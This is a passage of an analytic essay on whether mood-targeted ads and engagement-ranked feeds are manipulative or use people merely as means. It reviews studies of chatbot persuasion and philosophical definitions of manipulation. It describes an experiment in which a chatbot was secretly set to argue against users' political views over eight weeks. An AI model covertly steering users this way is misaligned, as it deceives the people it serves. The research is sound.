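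Telling people about the targeting may not protect them from it. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, political ads that matched a person's openness to experience kept their persuasive advantage even after a warning.

### Persuasion without targeting, and persuasion in ordinary use

An AI system can be very persuasive without knowing anyone's weaknesses. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and stood to win cash prizes. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale.

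When the researchers made the chatbots write short messages at human speed, the chatbots lost their advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. A group's persuasiveness also depended closely on how many factual claims it made per conversation, whether or not the claims were true. The chatbots seem to have won largely by supplying more material than a person can type.

The same researchers also measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the chatbot raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Since the experiment did not vary what the chatbot knew about each person, it cannot show whether targeting would have increased donations further. If a company's shopping assistant sells a lot of skin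 cream, an assessor should not conclude from the sales alone that it used customers' low moods, because a chatbot could sell that much without doing so.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about political opinions but less so about sales, because an ad's effect only needs to last until the user buys the cream.

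People in these experiments had agreed to have a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

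The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that, in a ballot on the question, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

One reason the covert effect was weak is that four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot to create openings. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. These arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

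This experiment tests concealment, and its lesson for advertising is limited. The chatbot had to wait for a suitable topic, but a platform that sells advertising space can show a skin-cream ad whatever the user is doing. The chatbot also timed its remarks by topic, regardless of whether the user was tired, lonely or upset. Velez and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a company can quietly change its users' politics by slipping remarks into their conversations, but they did not test whether an ad sells better to people who feel unattractive.

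### What engagement ranking does to a feed

Comparing a feed ranked by predicted response with one in a simpler order shows how the ranking changes what people do. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with one that showed the newest posts first. The ranking therefore changes behaviour, but people might stay longer because they like the feed better or because they find it harder to leave.

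Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tried to separate these explanations by asking users what they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the top ten posts from each of two feeds for 806 Twitter users: the feed Twitter's algorithm had ranked for engagement, and a feed of the newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users saw the posts in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown posts like it. Every user rated posts from both feeds and nobody was assigned to use either, so the study was not a randomised trial of the two feeds, though people sometimes describe it as one.

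The engagement-based feed contained more anger than a feed of the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. It also made readers feel angrier. Users still slightly preferred its posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less than the newest political posts, by 0.18. The critics' claim that ranking for engagement gives people what they do not want is therefore false in general, though it seems to hold for politics.

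Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by users' stated preferences, by reordering the roughly twenty posts that each user had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed posts from the user's political opponents and hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. People's considered preferences can be one-sided too, so a company that switched to ranking by them would not necessarily make its users more fair-minded.

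Milli and colleagues only partly answer the question about the late-night feed, because they compared feeds at a single point in time and did not look at whether the gap between what people watch and what they want to watch grows after midnight. If it does, that would be some evidence that the feed was working through tiredness or poor impulse control.

### Why the results seem to conflict

A reader who sees only one of these figures could conclude that targeting raises sales by half or that it hardly matters. The figures conflict partly because they use different units. If a 50% increase in purchases takes the share of people who buy from 0.2% to 0.3%, the ad has won one extra customer in a thousand. A shift of 0.43 points in average opinion could reflect small changes in many people, and it can't be converted into a percentage increase in purchases.

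A more important reason is that tailoring a message to a trait is different from exploiting a weakness. In the abstract of their 2017 paper, Matz and colleagues warn that psychological targeting could "covertly exploit weaknesses" in people's character, but the traits they tested were extraversion and openness to experience. An extravert who responds to a picture of a party isn't weak for doing so, and she can still ask whether she needs the make-up it advertises. Even if matching an ad to her personality works, we can't infer that timing an ad to her loneliness also works, nor can we infer that it doesn't from the small effect of personalised political arguments.

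Averages can also hide a susceptible minority. If a targeted message moves 2% of people by 20 points and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found for personalisation in 2025. Their published average doesn't show that this happened, but a small average can't rule out large effects on some people. This matters because the Kantian objection is made on behalf of each person, so the lack of effect on the other 98% doesn't answer it for the 2%.

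Some evidence counts against a hidden minority of people who are unusually easy to influence, at least for persuasion in general. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, and the chatbots had a clear advantage in 45 of them. Velez and colleagues likewise found few reliable differences between groups. But these characteristics are mostly lasting ones, so comparing groups would miss temporary susceptibility. A woman may generally be no easier to influence than her neighbours but much easier to influence on one bad evening.

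Findings about political attitudes are also a doubtful guide to purchases. Someone asked about immigration has probably heard the arguments before and has friends who would notice if she changed her mind. A tube of skin cream costs little, and she can buy it in seconds without telling anyone. This suggests that a low moment could matter more for shopping than for politics. But buying costs money, unlike moving a slider in a survey, so an ad may change how she feels about the cream without selling her any. The effect of targeting also varies within politics. Velez and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Ben Tappin and others in which attitudes to an immigration policy shifted clearly only when messages were targeted, while opinions on basic income shifted either way.

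People usually cite these experiments when they argue about manipulative targeting, but the experiments do not test it, because none of them compares the same message at a moment of inferred weakness and at another moment.

Where evidence is missing, critics sometimes cite Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that collected data on about 87 million Facebook users and worked for political campaigns. Sunstein quotes a former employee who said that the firm built models to target people's "inner demons". This account is good evidence of what the firm was trying to do, but very weak evidence that it succeeded, because a firm that sells influence has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) rightly calls the success that the firm's chief executive promoted "ostensible".

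### A direct test of the low-mood ad

The platform that runs the low-mood ad could measure the extra effect of the low mood with tools it probably already has. Advertising platforms commonly offer a "lift test", which randomly makes some users eligible to see an ad and withholds it from others. The platform could run one lift test among users it infers are feeling unattractive and another among the same kind of users on ordinary evenings, then subtract the second lift from the first, as in the formula above.

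Random assignment has to happen before the auction, and the analyst has to count everyone who was eligible, including those who never saw the ad. If she counts only the people who saw it, the delivery system again determines whom she compares, which is the problem Eckles and his co-authors raised.

Such a test needs a lot of people because so few of them buy anything. Take the version of the example in which the ad raises purchases from 0.5% to 0.9% in a low mood and from 0.2% to 0.4% on ordinary evenings. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.2-point difference between those two increases at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the platform would need about 39,000 people in each of the four groups, or 156,000 altogether. It would need more if many eligible users never saw the ad. A university laboratory can't easily recruit that many people at their low moments, but a large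 platform could do so during its ordinary business.

Experimenting on people who feel unattractive raises an ethical problem. The problem is less serious if the company already shows them the ad, because the experiment then withholds it from some of them. An assessor can reasonably ask a company that denies exploiting low moods to run this test, or to hand over the results if it already has.

To test the late-night feed, the video company could randomly choose some of the users whose feeds turn distressing after midnight and rank their videos as it would at noon, leaving the other users' feeds unchanged. It would compare how long the two groups watched and ask both the next day whether they were glad they had. If the daytime ranking cut viewing by twenty minutes and people were happier with their evening, the company would learn that its system had been keeping them up against their own wishes.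 If they watched less but regretted missing the news, its users would be more like the nurse who catches up after work than the insomniac.

A result near zero would mean little unless the test was large enough to detect an effect worth worrying about, and even then, a failed attempt to manipulate someone can still be wrong. A clearly positive result would show that the ad works better when the user feels unattractive, but not why. Her low mood might cloud her judgement, or it might make her more interested in information about skin cream.

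## Deciding whether the influence is manipulation

Suppose the platform runs the test and finds that the skin-cream ad sells more when users feel unattractive. An assessor still has to decide whether the ad manipulates them, and philosophers have offered many definitions of manipulation. Under almost all of them, the price ad is not manipulative. Philosophers disagree about the skin-cream ad, partly because some care most about what the user knows and others about how well she reasons or what the platform takes advantage of.

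### Bypassing reason, and why emotion is not enough

The simplest proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what someone does without any input from her deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message you never notice makes you buy a Coke. Neither ad bypasses reason in this way. The runner considers the price, and the woman who feels unattractive still looks at the cream and decides to buy it. But someone who gives in to a guilt trip also deliberates, and most people would call a guilt trip manipulative, so the proposal is too strict.

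A looser version requires only that some non-rational influence enter the person's deliberation. The low-mood ad then counts as manipulation if the user's mood helps to sell the cream, while the price ad does not, as long as the price is what sells the shoes. But the graphic health warning also counts, because a photograph of a diseased lung works by frightening or disgusting a smoker who already knows the facts, and few of us would call that manipulation.

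The warning seems acceptable because fear is a fitting response to a product that may kill him, and because the fear draws his attention to a fact that matters to his decision. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa the general point that emotions make some facts conspicuous, and that when emotions work properly, those facts are the relevant ones. Noggle contrasts this with a case in which Jack and his partner Jill, who is worried about losing her job, are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds her of the possible lay-offs to make her anxious enough that he can bully her into agreeing with him. Jill's anxiety about her job is reasonable, but it isn't relevant to which family they should visit.

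An emotional appeal is therefore suspect when the emotion doesn't fit the facts or has no bearing on the choice. The low-mood ad falls somewhere between the health warning and Jack's case. A woman's feelings about her looks have some bearing on whether to buy a skin cream. But if she feels unattractive because she slept badly, her skin may be much the same as yesterday, and she may have no more reason to buy the cream than she did then.

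### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. This means influencing her without her conscious awareness, or keeping her from becoming aware of the influence by undermining assumptions she can usually rely on. The manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden, so it is unclear whether the late-night feed counts as manipulation.

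*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, also from 2019, gives a fuller definition, in which the manipulator influences someone covertly "by targeting and exploiting" her decision-making vulnerabilities. *Online Manipulation* treats these as only the usual means, and hiddenness as the one strictly necessary condition. Suppose a shop shows the price ad at six in the evening because its records show that people buy shoes after work. The user doesn't know this and couldn't easily find out, but the shop doesn't seem to have manipulated her. The fuller definition gives the better result here, since having finished work is not a vulnerability.

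Two cases about a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink show why Susser and colleagues emphasise hiddenness. In one, his friends parade martinis in front of him. In the other, his friends know he worries about his weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol, expecting him to see them, and he decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues think only the friends who share the articles manipulate him, even though the articles lead him to a better decision. He can see what the friends with the martinis are doing and allow for it. By the same reasoning, the exercise prompt is manipulation if the user has no idea why it arrived when it did.

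They also consider a case very like the low-mood ad. Aiming ads at teenagers when they feel insecure, as Facebook allegedly allowed, would be "manipulative beyond any doubt", because few of the teenagers would know why they were seeing that ad at that moment. Someone who sees the price ad can easily guess why she is seeing it, since she has been searching for running shoes.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that people can know, when asked, that a platform targets ads and still not have it in mind while they are absorbed in a feed. This weakens a platform's defence that everybody knows about the targeting by now. Knowing that ads are personalised also doesn't tell a user that a particular ad appeared because she had been deleting photographs of herself. She might expect the platform to use her searches but be astonished that it was estimating her mood.

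The best counterexamples to the hiddenness condition are cases of open manipulation. Anne Barnhill, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), gives the example of a blatant guilt trip. Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to make a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, start drinking again so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply to such cases that if the colleague cannot resist, the employee has coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has simply acted on bad reasons.

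Neither description fits her well. Coercion usually involves a threat, and the employee hasn't threatened her. The second description, that bad reasons moved her, would also fit someone who fell for a weak argument. It leaves out that the employee chose what she would find hardest to refuse.

Susser and colleagues also hold that influence counts as manipulation only if it succeeds. They call a strategy a "manipulative practice" if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. An assessor can therefore criticise the targeting before anyone has measured its effect.

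### Playing on a weakness

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition fits the employee better. As Barnhill reports it, one person attempts to manipulate another when he attempts "the complex motivation" of her behaviour by deception or by playing on her supposed weakness. Motivation is complex if he presumes that it will alter her goals, usually by complicating them.

The price ad neither deceives nor plays on a weakness. The low-mood ad is truthful but still manipulative, because it plays on a weakness and Rudinow requires only that or deception. The word "supposed" is useful for judging platforms, which work with probabilities and are often wrong. If the platform shows the ad to a woman who was deleting photographs only because her phone was full, it has still attempted to manipulate her.

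Playing on a weakness is hard to define. Suppose a gambling helpline times its advertisement to moments when a man is losing money online. He is vulnerable then, and the helpline chooses the moment for that reason, but few people would call it manipulative. The reason seems to be that the ad would persuade him at least as well if he were thinking clearly and still needed help.

An assessor can make the same comparison for the skin cream. If the ad would sell just as well to calm women who were equally keen to improve their skin, the platform has found interested customers. If the extra sales would disappear, they depend on the weakness. A positive lift test doesn't show which is true, so the assessor needs evidence about how users think as well as what they buy.

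Jongepier and Klenk add that a trait may be a vulnerability in one setting and not in another. A liking for sugary food helped our ancestors but harms people surrounded by cheap calories. So it is better to describe the vulnerability together with its setting ("feels unattractive late in the evening, with a one-tap purchase on the screen") than to classify a whole group of users as vulnerable.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

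Noggle's 1996 paper defines manipulation as a kind of trickery that need not involve a lie. He pictures the manipulator as adjusting someone's "psychological levers", which are her beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has ideals. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the relevant ones. Her desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do, and her emotions should suit the situation. Acting manipulatively means trying to make her fall short of these ideals. The attempt need not be hidden. In one of Noggle's examples, Satan openly tempts Christ to break his fast. Noggle would presumably say the same of the friends with the martinis.

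The price ad gives the runner a true and relevant belief. The low-mood ad is harder to judge because the platform found the user's mood and did not create it. Noggle specifies in a footnote that a manipulator tries to make someone fall *further* short of the ideals than she already does. A critic therefore has to show that the advertiser was trying to make things worse, perhaps by making her think about her skin more than she should, or by tempting her to spend money she thinks she should save. An ad with a close-up of flawless skin and the words "Feel like yourself again" might do this, while an ad that listed the ingredients and the price might not, even if it appeared at the same moment.

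It also matters whose ideals we use. Noggle uses the influencer's own view of what is ideal for the target, so a racist who stirs up fears that he sincerely thinks justified is not acting manipulatively. Likewise, a cosmetics executive who really believed that unhappy women should worry more about their skin would not be manipulating them by encouraging that worry. Werner (2024) argues that even in an account centred on the influencer, it must matter whether his beliefs about the target's ideal state are valid. This seems right, since otherwise an advertiser's false beliefs about what is ideal for people could make his influence count as less manipulative.

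Barnhill's 2014 definition does not refer to the influencer's opinion. It requires direct influence that makes someone fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present context. The exercise prompt leaves the user better off, so it is manipulation by this definition only if it makes her fall short in a way that is typically not in people's self-interest.

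Emotional blackmail is a problem for both versions. If a man will sulk for a week unless his friend does what he wants, she may give in because she correctly believes he will sulk and reasonably wants to avoid it. He seems to have manipulated her, even though nothing is wrong with her beliefs, desires or emotions.

### Pressure, and the idea that manipulation induces mistakes

Some philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that makes refusing unpleasant, but not unpleasant enough to amount to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't.

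Neither ad applies pressure of this kind, since users can scroll past without penalty. The low-mood ad would if the app kept showing the cream, or if the button for closing the ad read "No, I don't care about my skin". Pressure can't fully define manipulation, though. A library that fines people for returning books late pressures them without manipulating them, and Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello mostly by insinuation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

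In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure with a single definition of manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, as in his earlier account, or an *akratic* choice, one made against the person's own judgement about what is best. For example, a parent makes an akratic choice by buying a nagging teenager a phone while still thinking it a bad idea.

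The runner may also make a mistake, such as buying the wrong size, but the price ad doesn't depend on it. The low-mood ad is manipulation if it works by getting the woman to overrate the cream or to buy it against her better judgement. The friend of the sulking man is again a good counterexample to Noggle's account. If the man only wants to choose the restaurant, giving in may be the wisest thing she can do, and then she has made no mistake. Noggle has to say either that she acted against her better judgement or that the man did not manipulate her, and both are hard to believe.

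### Failing to track reasons

Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, involves intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. This explains the graphic health warning well, because a frightened smoker may weigh the risk better than a complacent one. By Hanna's standard, the low-mood ad is manipulative if the company uses the woman's mood on purpose and she weighs the purchase worse as a result. (Michael Klenk looks instead for carelessness about whether an influence reveals reasons to the target.)

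Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Barnhill describes three ways this can happen. The manipulator may not believe that reasons support what he wants the other person to do. He may believe that they do but not be motivated by them. Or he may use a method that doesn't reliably track them, like a son who tricks his mother into going to the hospital when she needs to be there.

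The requirement about motives is too demanding for commerce. Gorin describes a politician who wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it. If she manipulates the voters, then the shop in the price ad seems to manipulate the runner, because it would advertise its shoes for the money whether or not he had a reason to buy them. One could answer that everybody knows shops advertise to make money, but then the test for manipulation would again depend on whether something is hidden.

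The requirement about methods is more helpful. The platform shows the low-mood ad when the user feels unattractive, but that feeling is a poor guide to whether she has reason to buy skin cream. A search for dry-skin remedies would be a better guide. But an assessor must also decide which reasons count. The user may have a reason to cheer herself up tonight and another to save money, and an assessor who considers only the money is setting her priorities for her.

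### Disrespect for reflective choice

In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein accepts that manipulation has no single definition but proposes one that captures many cases. He defines it as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". His 2016 version covered influence that does not *sufficiently* engage this capacity.

It is hard to say how much reflection is enough. Barnhill discusses Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which identified potential supporters and sent each of them his positions on the issues they cared about most. Suppose every message was true. The voters thought about policies that mattered to them, but the messages did not prompt them to consider policies they might have disliked. The price ad is selective too, since the shop won't mention that a rival's shoes last longer. Most people accept this from a shop but might expect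 more from someone who wants to govern them. They would probably also expect a lender to encourage more reflection than a company selling skin cream, which makes Sunstein's verdict on the low-mood ad uncertain.

The newer wording already defines manipulation as a failure of respect, so a Kantian critic cannot use it to show that the platform fails to respect the user. Lies and paternalistic coercion are also failures to respect personal autonomy, as Sunstein himself accepts in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), so disrespect does not distinguish manipulation from them.

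### Manipulation as a cluster of features

Given so many counterexamples, one option is to give up on defining manipulation, as Shlomo Cohen does in his 2025 book. Its opening chapter, *An Elusive Concept*, describes manipulation as pervasive but not well understood. Cohen thinks no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture it. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, to which a case belongs more or less depending on how closely it resembles the clearest examples. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism holds the cluster together.

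The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists features that make the metaphor apt, including getting into the target's head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, affecting her in unwanted ways, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The low-mood ad probably has all of these features, although the woman may turn out to like the cream. The price ad has hardly any.

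Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more easily, and he thinks social life depends on a great deal of this. On his view, showing that the low-mood ad is manipulation does not show that anything is wrong with it. In ordinary usage, by contrast, "manipulative" is nearly always a criticism. Because the features come in degrees and have no fixed weights, two careful assessors could agree on every fact about an ad and still disagree about whether it is manipulation.

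### What a label would change

Suppose the platform adds a line beneath the skin-cream ad: "Shown because you seem sad."

If manipulation must be hidden, this line can end it. Susser and colleagues argue that once we become aware of an influence, we take it into account when we decide. The user may still buy the cream, but she does so knowing what the platform is doing. She has to notice the line, so putting it on a settings page would not be enough. She also has to understand it. If she supposed that the platform was trying to cheer her up, when its real reason was that sad users buy more, the influence would still be hidden, because the line would have encouraged a false assumption.

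If playing on a weakness is enough to make an influence manipulative, even a clear label may change little. The platform still chooses the moment because the user is easier to influence then, and reminding her that she is sad could make her sadder. If the test is how well she reasons, as it is for Hanna, the label matters only if it helps her reason better. Some evidence suggests it may not. In one experiment, political ads matched to people's personalities kept their advantage even after a warning, though nobody was targeted for being sad.

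By the hiddenness definition, then, a company could answer the charge of manipulation with a five-word disclosure and keep its targeting and perhaps most of its extra sales. That defence seems too easy. If a man tells a drunk friend, "I'm asking you for a loan now because you're generous when you drink," he is being frank but still taking advantage of him. Susser and colleagues could reply that the friend now knows enough to refuse, but that reply works only if he is sober enough to use what he knows.

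If the platform discloses what it is doing, the user can no longer complain that she could not have known, but she can still complain that it exploited her weakness. The Kantian objection depends on this second complaint, so Rudinow's definition suits it better, provided the assessor also checks, as with the gambling helpline, that the influence persuades the user through her weakness.

### A procedure for the assessor

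Barnhill advises against spending much effort on deciding whether an influence is manipulation. Philosophers are unlikely to agree on a definition, and the practical question is whether and how the influence is objectionable. She also worries that a precise definition would lead people to stop examining bad practices that don't quite meet it. The labelled skin-cream ad could go unexamined for this reason. She recommends finding the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and assessing it directly.

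A Kantian critic can follow this advice, because none of the four lines of her objection contains the word "manipulation". She needs to show that the influence engages a weakness instead of offering reasons. The definitions are still useful for knowing what to look for. Several of these questions come from Barnhill's checklist.

1. Could the user easily have worked out why she was seeing this message at this moment? Ask some users to guess, and compare their answers with the platform's records.
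2. Is anything in the message false, or true but misleading?
3. Which weakness did the system respond to, and would the message have worked as well on someone with the same needs who was thinking clearly?
4. If the message relies on an emotion, does the emotion fit the facts, and does it bear on this choice?
5. Does it cost the user anything to refuse, such as repeated interruptions or an attempt to shame her?
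6. Did she act against her own judgement or on an inflated idea of the product? Her opinion the next day is some evidence, though people also regret purchases that nobody manipulated them into.
7. How much reflection does the decision call for? A loan calls for more than a lipstick.

The price ad should raise no concern on any of these, unless the advertised bargain is misleading. The critic's best evidence against the low-mood ad will probably be that users could not guess the reason for its timing and that clear-headed buyers are less interested. The company's best defence is that the ad was truthful and easy to ignore.

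When the answers all agree, the assessor can use the word "manipulation" without misleading anyone. When they conflict, she should describe the troubling feature instead. For the labelled ad, she might write, "The platform chose this moment because the user was sad and sad users buy more. It told her this, and the ad still sold twice as much." A company can dispute that description with evidence rather than argue indefinitely about what "manipulative" means.

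She then has to ask whether the feature is objectionable, given the relationship between the two parties. A therapist may respond to a patient's low mood because the patient came for help with it. Someone who opens an app to look at friends' photographs has not asked the company to respond to her mood.

The entry for the exercise prompt would be almost the same as for the original low-mood ad. The app inferred that the user felt unattractive, chose that moment because she would be easier to influence, and did not tell her. The prompt might not count as manipulation under Barnhill's definition, because the user benefited, but it would under Susser and colleagues'. The assessor can ask whether the app was entitled to treat her that way without first choosing between the definitions.

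## Testing whether the person is used merely as a means

Suppose an assessor has established that the platform timed its skin-cream ad to reach the woman when she felt unattractive and would be easier to sell to. A Kantian critic still has to show that the platform used her merely as a means.

The platform clearly used her as a means. Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, thinks that whether an agent uses someone as a means depends on the agent's own reasoning. She imagines a woman at a dark music festival who sits down on what she takes to be a large bag but is a man in a drunken coma. An onlooker might say that she is using the man as a seat, but in her own reasoning she is using a bag. The user and her mood are part of the platform's plan, so it makes no such mistake. The shop in the price ad also uses the runner as a means, so the dispute is about the word "merely".

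The platform's maxim might be: "To sell more cream, we will show a user the skin-cream ad when we infer that she feels unattractive, because she is easier to sell to then." This assumes that somebody chose the timing on purpose and that a company can have a maxim.

Kant explains the test very briefly. He writes that the lender who receives a false promise cannot possibly agree to the borrower's behaviour "and so himself contain the end of this action". Some philosophers base their test on the words about agreement, and others on the words about the end.

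### Could she possibly consent?

Onora O'Neill's essay *Between consenting adults* (1990), first published in 1985, is the best-known attempt to base the test on agreement. On her reading, I use you merely as a means if I act on a maxim you could not possibly consent to, which is different from one you did not consent to or would not be sensible to consent to. O'Neill thinks that you can consent only if you can also refuse, and that you can refuse only if withholding your agreement would stop me or make me change what I do. A lender cannot refuse a borrower's plan without knowing about it, and a mugger's victim cannot refuse the mugger's plan despite knowing about it.

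The woman who sees the low-mood ad can scroll past the skin cream, but she cannot refuse being targeted when her mood is low, because the platform never tells her about the timing. Being able to refuse the purchase is not enough, even though the platform asks her only to buy. Kant's lender could also have declined to lend, but he had no chance to refuse a loan that the borrower did not intend to repay, and Kant condemns the borrower's maxim.

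An assessor can apply the test by imagining that the platform offers a switch. It asks each user, "May we show you beauty ads when you seem to feel unattractive?" and doesn't time ads this way for anyone who says no. If nine in ten refuse, most of the extra sales will probably disappear, which would show that the plan depends on not asking. The shoe shop could offer a similar switch for searches and would probably lose much less, because people looking for shoes tend to want to know what they cost. A label saying "Shown because you seem sad" would not replace the switch, because it tells the woman about the timing without letting her prevent it.

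Critics have found many innocent acts that fail O'Neill's test. Samuel Kerstein gives the example of an unconscious jogger who cannot consent to a passer-by giving her CPR. Japa Pallikkathayil points out that a suspect who withholds consent cannot stop a police officer from arresting him, although Kant thought the state may use force to uphold its laws. She also imagines someone who decides how to dress by looking out of the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats. He is using those people, and they have no chance to refuse.

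The coat example is the most important one for platforms, which often use people in this way. A shoe company that counts searches to decide how many pairs to make is using the people who searched, but it is hard to see what they could complain about. So a person's inability to refuse is not enough to show that anyone has wronged her.

O'Neill's test works better if the assessor asks whether the plan *depends* on the person's having no chance to refuse. The man at the window could ignore every pedestrian who objected and still judge the weather from the rest. The rescuer would be delighted if the jogger could answer for herself. But the platform would lose its extra sales if the woman had a chance to refuse. The police officer's plan also depends on denying that chance, but she has the law's authority to override a refusal, and a cosmetics company has no comparable authority.

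Kleingeld objects that people can fail the test without using anyone. If I let you drown because my maxim is never to help, you cannot agree to my maxim, but I haven't used you. This is a fair criticism of the test as a definition of mere use, but it makes no difference to the low-mood ad, because the platform does use the woman. O'Neill also didn't think that avoiding mere use was enough, because she saw using someone as only one way of failing to treat them as a person.

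### Could she share the end?

If Kant's point is about ends, we have to ask whether the woman could share the platform's end in showing her the ad. The relevant end is the more immediate one of selling her this cream tonight. The platform's ultimate end won't help, because almost anyone could share an aim like earning enough to pay the staff. Even someone who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it might intend to spend it on curing cancer.

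The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible meanings of "cannot share". Thomas Hill suggests that it is logically impossible for the lender to share the borrower's end, since someone who hands over money without expecting it back is making a gift, not a loan. The low-mood ad involves no such impossibility, because a woman who owned shares in the cosmetics company could want it to sell cream to unhappy people, including herself. But this is a weak defence, because a mugger might pass the same test. His victim might already want him to have $100, but not recognise him when handing it over at gunpoint.

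Christine Korsgaard asks whether the agent's behaviour prevents the other person from choosing whether to contribute to the agent's end. Whether the ad passes this test depends on how we describe the platform's end. If the end is to sell the woman skin cream, she can see this and decide whether to go along. If it is to sell her skin cream by showing her the ad when she feels unattractive, the platform prevents her from deciding by not telling her about the timing. The fuller description seems more accurate, since the platform deliberately estimated her mood.

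However, innocent people can also fail the test on this reading. Kerstein describes some young men, lost in the Rocky Mountains without water, who follow another hiker down but stay out of sight because they are embarrassed. They prevent him from choosing whether to guide them, but few of us would say that they wronged him. Lina Papadaki proposes that preventing a choice matters only if the person had a right to make it. That clears the young men, but a critic of the low-mood ad must then show that the woman had a right to decide whether her mood would be used to sell her things.

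Kleingeld adds that end-sharing tests can be too lenient. A surgeon might take one man's organs against his will to save five patients, and a radical altruist could share that end. If a test requires only that the man *could* share it, the test wrongly implies that the surgeon does not use him merely as a means.

A third interpretation takes "cannot" to mean "cannot rationally". Kant held that anyone who wills an end must also will the necessary means in her power or else give up the end. Someone determined to buy a house therefore can't rationally aim to give the deposit to her niece. Suppose the woman has resolved to spend no more than $40 a month on cosmetics, has already spent $35, and would keep to that limit if she thought about it. The cream costs $30, so she can't rationally share the aim that she buy it tonight. Her neighbour, who has no budget and enjoys trying new creams, can share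 it. The platform shows them both the ad without finding out whether either has such a limit.

This reading takes account of the woman's own plans, which the others largely ignore. But it gives an odd result when the price ad reaches a runner who needs every dollar for his deposit. He can't rationally share the shop's aim of selling him shoes this month, yet the shop has only told him a price and left him free to say no. The critic needs to explain what is wrong with how a seller gets someone to act, as well as whose plans the sale would upset.

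### Would the platform stop if she said no?

Kleingeld's own test is about the platform's attitude to the woman's consent. On this test, the platform uses her merely as a means if it uses her for its ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on her genuine actual consent to being used in that way and for that end. Kleingeld notes that Kant introduces the lender as someone who does *not* share the borrower's end, and mentions that the lender cannot share it only to explain why he doesn't. In lectures from the period when he was writing the *Groundwork*, Kant reportedly said that a servant under contract "must also will it."

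Someone who consents can still be used merely as a means. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who performs dangerous medical experiments on prisoners. One of them genuinely consents because he believes the results will benefit humanity. The dictator still uses him merely as a means, since she would have gone ahead without his consent. Similarly, suppose 3% of users would gladly accept beauty ads at their low moments. If the platform shows the ads to everyone without caring who agrees, it uses those 3% merely as means.

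Claudia Blöser changed the example so that the dictator takes only volunteers. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, replies that a dictator who does this to avoid resistance still uses the volunteers merely as means, because the dictator has not adopted the condition of taking only volunteers on principle. By that standard, a platform that installs a consent switch only because a regulator insists on it would also fail. An assessor can't observe a company's principles directly, but she can check how it behaves when respecting a refusal costs money and no law requires it. If the company offers the switch only where the law requires one, it is probably doing so only to comply.

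Kleingeld allows for honest mistakes. A medical researcher who takes due care but is deceived by a subject's identical twin has not used the subject merely as a means. A man who ignores a woman's obvious discomfort and believes that she consents to sex doesn't have this excuse, because his false belief is his own fault. A platform that assumes its users have agreed because they clicked through its terms may be similarly at fault, depending on what counts as real consent in that setting.

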